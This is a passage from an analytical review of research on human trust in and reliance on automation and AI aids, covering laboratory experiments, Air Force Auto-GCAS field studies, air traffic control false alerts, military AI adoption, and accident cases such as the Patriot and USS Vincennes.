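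Even an experiment that covers several domains may not show why their results differ. Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, varied reliability in recommendation systems, a game in which a person and two AI agents chased a moving target, and a simulated decision task with robots. Explanations and extra control could make people trust the recommendation systems too much, and lower reliability reduced this effect. In the chase, the effect of lower reliability depended on the environment. But each domain had its own task and participants, so differences in the results could have several causes. Making an aid less reliable to curb excessive trust would make sense only if the gain from users' own checking outweighed the extra errors.

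Few of these comparisons measured whether people would delegate a task. In one decision experiment, context and risk both affected whether the 43 participants delegated the task to an automated agent or did it themselves.

### Cars, robots and medical systems

Studies differ on which domains people trust most, which suggests that domain alone doesn't determine trust. Health was the least trusted domain among the students and older adults who read the 16 stories. But medical devices came first in a survey by McDonald, Mehta and Hopko (2021) that compared them with vehicles, robots and cyber aids. On the survey's separate trust index, cyber aids came first and medical devices second. Vehicles and robots were the least trusted on both measures, although older adults had trusted transport most in the stories. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people trusted written advice about medicine and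 wellness slightly more than advice about finance or information about AI.

In the stories, "health" meant a few devices such as pacemakers. In the survey it meant medical devices in general, and in the experiment it meant paragraphs of advice, so the differences in trust are unsurprising. McDonald and colleagues found that familiarity, perceived importance and usefulness, and a general tendency to trust automation contributed most to their trust index. A designer would probably learn more from asking about these factors than from looking up how much people trust the domain.

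In *Identifying Factors that Influence Trust*, Carlson, Desai and colleagues (2013) surveyed people about either self-driving cars or medical diagnosis software and received 737 usable responses. People rated how much each of about 30 factors would influence their trust. The system's past performance, research on its reliability and its ability to stay up to date ranked in the top third for both. Understanding how the system works ranked in the top third for cars but the bottom third for diagnosis, where people cared more about the doctor's ability to use the software. Carlson and colleagues propose a core model of trust with additions for each domain.

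People may be poor judges of what influences them. Popularity came second to last for cars in the survey, yet students in the London route-planning experiments initially trusted a planner more if a majority had endorsed it. The survey is better evidence of what people think should matter than of what actually influences their trust.

Carlson and colleagues also argue that some influences on trust in mobile robots had not been found in earlier research on industrial automation, although the two share others. This is plausible because a robot, unlike a pasteuriser's pump, moves around and may respond late to a command in surroundings its operator can't see. In an earlier survey by Desai, 386 people watched videos of robots in a hallway and rated 17 possible influences on trust. Reliability and predictability were among the top six. The delay between a command and the robot's response was in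 the middle third, and the robot's size, its speed and awareness of its surroundings were in the bottom third. So these people rated the influences most specific to moving machines below two that apply equally to a pump. But they only watched the robots, and someone who had to steer one might care more about delay.

### When one device fails

In Muir and Moray's pasteuriser experiments, distrust did not spread beyond the pump. Later experiments on system-wide trust found that it could spread further. Winter, Rice and Reid describe three of them in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*. In a 2010 experiment, people flew a simulated drone while two aids each monitored one gauge, and an unreliable aid lowered trust in the reliable one. Because the unreliable aid was half of that system, later experiments used four gauges and then eight, with only one unreliable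 aid, and distrust still spread. In the four-gauge experiment, it spread even though participants had accurate information about each aid's reliability. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms caused more distrust to spread than misses did.

Winter and colleagues then asked 98 people to imagine being passengers on a four-hour flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake and that the pilot had blamed faulty automation. These people had less trust in the masks and also in the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screens. Trust in most of these other devices was lower by nearly as much as trust in the masks.

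Winter and colleagues call this partly illogical because the masks have nothing to do with the landing gear, but the same airline maintains both. Suppose one airline in ten maintains its aircraft badly, and that masks drop by mistake on one in 100 of its flights, compared with one in 1,000 for other airlines. If the masks drop by mistake, the chance that the passenger is on a badly maintained aircraft rises from 10% to about 53%, so the passenger has good reason to worry about the landing gear. This reasoning applies less well to the gauges, because those participants had been told how reliable each aid was.

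People can sometimes judge two aids separately. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), people searched a simulated office building with help from two teammates that monitored ground robots. They adjusted their trust in and reliance on each teammate to match its actual reliability, but the reliability of one still biased how they treated the other. The size and direction of this bias depended on whether the teammates were two humans, two similar robots or two dissimilar robots, so an unreliable teammate did not always reduce trust in a reliable one. After an obvious error, people were also less likely to agree with a human teammate than with a robot that had made the same error, which is more evidence against the "perfect automation" account.

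Domains can also be compared within a single general-purpose AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for three tasks in varying order. It was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. When people's estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three to four points higher. At that rate, someone who finished the picture questions believing the AI was 90% accurate would start planning travel with an estimate 18 to 24 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task believing it was 30% accurate.

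Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of beliefs between tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, because a model's performance on one task is some evidence of how well it will do on another. Beliefs about accuracy strongly predicted whether people let the AI answer. The role of self-confidence is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, it separately reduced use of the AI, but according to the introduction, it made no difference after allowing for beliefs. Each task had its own fixed level of AI accuracy, so the experiment can show how beliefs carry over but not whether people treat grammar and travel differently.

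When people's trust in a system changes on one kind of task, the change usually carries over only partly to other tasks. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), an AI gave confident but wrong answers to either maths or trivia questions. People then trusted it differently on the two kinds of question, so they didn't simply lose trust in the whole system.

Distrust may also spread between separate systems. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites evidence that people generalise from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one person's failure to other people. A poor route planner might therefore make soldiers more suspicious of a good target-recognition aid, but none of these experiments tested that combination.

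### How widely the findings hold

The table starts with the findings that have held across the widest range of tasks and ends with those that vary most between studies.

| Finding | Where it held | Where it failed or was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Trust is lower when an aid makes more errors | Plant control, traffic information, truck planning, missile game | Cadets and older adults reading stories; aids whose reliability changed gradually |
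| People use automation more when they trust it more than themselves | Plant control, route planning, simulated warehouse and ship identification | One AI used for several tasks |
| Distrust spreads from one part of a system to others | Drone gauges, aircraft devices, different tasks for one AI | Separate equipment in the pasteuriser; paired ground robots |
| Consistent behaviour or errors support trust | Original pasteuriser, London route planners, good missile agents | Repeated pasteuriser experiment; poor missile agents |
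| People trust a human expert more than a machine | Loans, X-rays, chemical containers | Human advisers who were not experts |
| People who report more trust also depend more on the system | Missile game, drone swarm | Army aviators; low correlation on average across studies |
| False alarms do more harm than misses | Drone monitoring, tank search | Baggage screening, cockpit traffic display |
| An error costs a machine more trust than a person | Suggested by the Fort Sill slides | Loans, X-rays, chemical containers, ground robots |
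| People trust automation more in some domains than in others | Within individual studies | The order of the domains changes between studies |

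## Field studies, surveys and accident investigations

In most of these experiments, participants who trusted a bad aid lost a few points or a small bonus and went home after an hour or two. Studies of systems in service cover users with more at stake, such as fighter pilots, who may leave an automatic system switched on for years. That system may one day save the pilot's life or take the controls at the wrong moment. These studies also cover real emergencies, which are so rare that many users never experience one.

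These studies lack experimental control. Researchers can't make a collision-avoidance system 70% reliable for half a squadron to see how trust changes. If pilots trust a system that rarely interferes, flies the way they do and has a good reputation, researchers can't separate the three influences through interviews. Users who disliked a system may also have switched it off or changed jobs before the study began.

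### A fighter that takes the controls

Pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they have lost their sense of which way is up or blacked out in a tight turn. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry software to prevent this, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). When it detects an imminent crash, it levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. Pilots can switch it off, so leaving it on is a form of reliance.

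Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). Earlier systems were prone to false alarms and only gave warnings, which are useless to an unconscious pilot. The designers of Auto-GCAS made doing no harm their first priority, staying out of the pilot's way their second, and avoiding the ground their third.

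To meet the second aim, the engineers had to find out how long the system could wait. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety to show whether they had acted sooner or later than they meant to. A short interval separates the point where pilots would pull up anyway from the point where even the hardest pull-up would fail to clear the ground. The engineers call it the nuisance budget. If the system acts within it, a conscious pilot has little reason to resent the interference.

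The test pilots' trust depended most on the system's ability to avoid false alarms, and next on its reliability. They also valued a cue on the head-up display, two arrowheads that close on each other as a crash approaches, because it let them anticipate when the system would act. They liked the manoeuvre too, which matched their training. The pilots experienced all four features together, so this ranking relies on what they said in interviews.

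The reliability figure, close to 98%, is the share of ground collisions that the system should prevent. In signal detection terms, it is a hit rate, so it doesn't measure the needless activations that worried pilots most. Suppose that two of every 100,000 flights would end in such a crash. If the system prevented both but also took over needlessly on one flight in 1,000, there would be 100 needless takeovers for every two that prevented a crash. To be acceptable, the system had to take over needlessly far less often than that.

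The Air Force began fitting Auto-GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. Pilots had resisted it fiercely, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of military research slides. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in November and December 2014 in crashes of the kind the system prevents, and that the system saved two others within four months of its introduction. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

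Researchers tracked operational pilots' opinions of Auto-GCAS as its use spread. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes plans for a four-year study with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports that pilots interviewed in the first year generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree. Their trust was based partly on the lives it had saved, and they kept what the researchers call a healthy scepticism. They attributed its faults to hardware, as Lee and See would expect.

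In a survey of 142 operational Air Force pilots, only about 12% had experienced an activation of the system. The others had never seen it activate, so they had to judge it by that, by what they knew of its design and by other pilots' stories. Users of the erratic London route planners similarly relied on other people's opinions. In Muir's terms, these pilots' trust is largely faith.

Predictability may create a risk here. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots could use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would, treating a safety system as a combat tool. Ho and colleagues found that the cue could change how pilots fly. The missile game gave people good reason to exploit a predictable aid, but a pilot who flies up to the point where Auto-GCAS activates has used up a safety margin that its designers assumed pilots would keep.

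Pilots' use of Auto-GCAS is also weak evidence that they trust it. In Giardina's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, an Air Force article, Lyons says that anyone who has cruise control in their car and uses it obviously trusts it. But pilots may leave Auto-GCAS on because doing so takes no effort and the system hardly ever interferes, without having thought much about whether it would save them.

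### False alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers get many more false alarms. Their software gives a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to come too close. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that at US centres handling aircraft en route, 62% of these alerts were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. The estimates drew partly on how often and how quickly controllers responded, so they may include some genuine alerts that controllers ignored.

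Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks from around 497 conflict alerts. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long the controller took to respond, and whether the aircraft ended up closer than the rules allow (a loss of separation). Of the alerts, 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses, or more losses of separation. The study therefore found no sign that false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones.

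This seems to contradict the drone simulation, in which frequent false alarms slowed student pilots' responses. The radar tracks suggest a reason for the difference. Controllers often responded before the alert sounded because they were watching the same traffic and had already seen the problem, whereas the student pilots were busy flying and searching for targets and needed the alert to know when to look.

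The controllers' prompt responses don't show that they trusted the alerts or even tolerated the false ones, because a controller who has already turned an aircraft before an alert isn't complying with it. The study is better evidence that false alerts do little harm to skilled people who are monitoring the raw data anyway, but even that conclusion depends on comparing facilities that differ in other ways. A busy centre might have both more false alerts and more practised controllers, whose skill could hide any harm.

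A result from US centres, where about half the alerts were true, may not hold where almost none are. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a control system for upper airspace in West Africa that gave 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, about one a day. Experts judged 313 of them false. That is a positive predictive value of 0.6%, compared with nearly 20% for the improved Conflict Probe. A controller who dismissed every alert without looking would nearly always be right, but would lose the last safeguard against a collision.

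### Years with the same system

Experience can also make people tolerant of faults. The logistics experts in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* had used an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. They readily pointed out its flaws but had come to trust it. Unlike the students at Fort Sill, they had time to learn which flaws mattered. The interviews included only people who had stayed in the job, so they would have missed anyone who gave up on the planner early and left.

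Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the planner disrupted the experts' trust by making the planner harder to understand and control. Updates had also caused trouble on Bansal's simulated assembly line, and the interviews show that they can do the same in ordinary work, among people with years of practice. The interviews can't show whether each change was worthwhile, since the experts might have lost trust in an unimproved planner for other reasons.

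The experts also overrode decisions they knew to be correct in order to protect their colleagues' well-being. For example, the system's cheapest schedule might give one driver a third late finish in a row. A log of accepted and rejected plans would record the override as disuse, even though the expert understood the system. Greater accuracy would not have changed the expert's decision, because the system was optimizing for a different goal.

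Dependence can also grow with experience. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports a four-week trial in which 29 drivers used a system that helps with steering and speed. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel with the system on than when driving manually, though the pattern differed between the three groups. The change resembles the complacency found in laboratories, but it would not have appeared in a session of an hour or two. Behaviour alone can't show whether the drivers trusted the system more or had grown bored.

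### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries using a task with a military setting. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser was described either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained.

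Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, those who know a little to be overconfident in it, and those who know a lot to judge it best. The chance that participants changed their answer after advice from an AI was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most.

The measure does not establish that the peak was "automation bias", because it also counted switches from a wrong answer to a right one. In the practice rounds, participants were right only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to listen to an aid described as extensively tested. The researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the adviser described as better tested was no more accurate. Participants read about its quality but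 had no record of its performance.

The results fit the rule about trust and self-confidence better. When an AI advised them, participants who got no practice answers right switched more than 25% of the time, while those with perfect scores switched 18% of the time. Practice scores measure self-confidence only indirectly, but participants had received feedback on each practice answer, so they could tell how well they had done.

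Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| General trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Followed wrong advice from an AI (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
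| Changed answer, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The two groups reported almost the same trust in AI, but cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. A questionnaire about trust in AI would not have revealed this difference. Cadets also paid attention to how much testing the adviser had undergone, while the young people in the public sample hardly did. Cadets from the same academy had ignored reliability in Pak and colleagues' stories about everyday devices, but evidently they don't always ignore it.

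Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI may explain the cadets' caution, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. The estimates in the table adjust for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, so the cadets had seen three more years of AI and its mistakes.

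The researchers also report that the cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did (44.4% and 45.1%), and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. The published counts cast doubt on this comparison. The 702 members of the public each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible versions of a round included AI advice, so about 1,560 of their rounds should have included it. The comparison covers 1,592, so it apparently includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who started with the correct answer, received correct advice and kept the answer would then be counted as rejecting the advice. The cadets probably started with the correct answer more often, so similar rates would mean that they actually rejected correct advice less often.

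### What the US Air Force is asking of its airmen

In 2026 trust became a practical concern for the US Air Force as it planned to use AI agents. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reported in September that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions. In July, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall had said he thought simulations and exercises would be the key to building operators' trust in collaborative combat aircraft, which are semi-autonomous and uncrewed (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

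At an Air Force conference in September, Michael Hiatt, the technology chief of the weapons company Epirus, said that trust is crucial when an airman has only seconds to stop a swarm of drones. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Hiatt wants people to supervise each decision at first but eventually to start the process and then stand outside it. He said the difficulty is building trust in weapons that already work.

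These statements express what the speakers want and are not evidence of how much airmen trust AI. Experience with Auto-GCAS partly supports Kendall, because the test pilots' trust grew when they saw the system perform. But if exercises contain more targets than real patrols, operators may learn to trust a system's alerts more than they should in service.

New permissions could also increase dependence without any change in trust. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures might require personnel to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who makes a mistake by following such a procedure has not shown automation bias, because the organisation decided how much he should rely on the algorithm.

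### Accidents after too much trust, or too little

In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification of the Patriot, an air-defence missile system, contributed to two separate accidents that killed three people. One of the accidents involved a Royal Air Force Tornado. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Established practice made things worse, because it favoured leaving the system on its automated settings.

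Patriot crews may depend on the system whether or not they trust it, though people often cite the Patriot as a case of too much trust in a machine. The crews work with the settings they are given, and when a missile seems to be approaching, they may have no time to form a separate opinion. More sceptical crews might have helped, but so might a different default or a better identification system, and the accidents alone can't show which would have helped most.

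The 1995 grounding of the *Royal Majesty* is closer to the usual idea of misuse, since the ship's crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. In the Air Force article, Lyons gives the more everyday example of drivers who follow satellite navigation into a lake, and calls it a clear case of too much trust. That may well be right, though the driver might also have had poor visibility or not been looking at the road. Investigators can establish what somebody did, but they usually have to guess at the attitude behind it.

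Accidents can also happen when people depend too little on automation. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. *Distrust of Automation* examines why crews are reluctant to use automation, using the crash of a Black Hawk helicopter that killed seven US Marines and four Louisiana guardsmen.

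The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, can't count as evidence of misplaced trust in AI until an investigation settles whether AI selected the school, whether it gave wrong information about it, and whether anyone approved the strike because they trusted it. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, which applies AI to target identification, extensively in the war against Iran. The system gave commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Neither the use of AI in the campaign nor that warning establishes what role AI played in the strike or why it was approved.

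### The cases that investigators never see

Even a well-documented accident is a poor guide to whether people depend on a system too much. Suppose a crew has to identify 10,000 aircraft. The system is right 99% of the time, the crew alone would be right 97% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the crew always follows the system, the results are as follows:

| | Crew alone would be right | Crew alone would be wrong |
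|---|---|---|
| System right | 9,603 | 297 |
| System wrong | 97 | 3 |

The crew makes 100 errors with the system and would have made 300 without it. But investigators look only at the 100 errors. In 97 of them, they find that the crew followed the system when its own judgment would have been right, and they reasonably blame too much trust. Nobody reports the 297 errors that the system prevented. If the crew ignored the system because of the investigation, its errors would rise to 300.

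Accident reports are useful for showing how dependence on an automated system can fail. Investigators may find a misleading display or a default setting that nobody questioned, and one such case can justify a repair. To judge whether a crew should depend on the system less, they would also need to know how often following it had turned out well.

Accidents that happen where no automated aid is available are also missing from the comparison, because they aren't counted as failures to use automation. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement in the same place. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos opposes letting machines decide to kill, but he thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions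 might have changed the outcome.

Some field studies avoid this bias by recording successes as well as failures. Wickens and colleagues used radar tracks from both true and false conflict alerts, whether or not the aircraft came too close. The count of Auto-GCAS saves is an even rarer kind of evidence because it covers occasions when depending on the system was right. Some of those pilots might have recovered by themselves, but probably few, because the system waits until most pilots would already have pulled up. The count leaves out any crashes or near misses that happened because pilots flew lower when they had the system. To detect those, the Air Force would have to compare how pilots flew before and after they had it.
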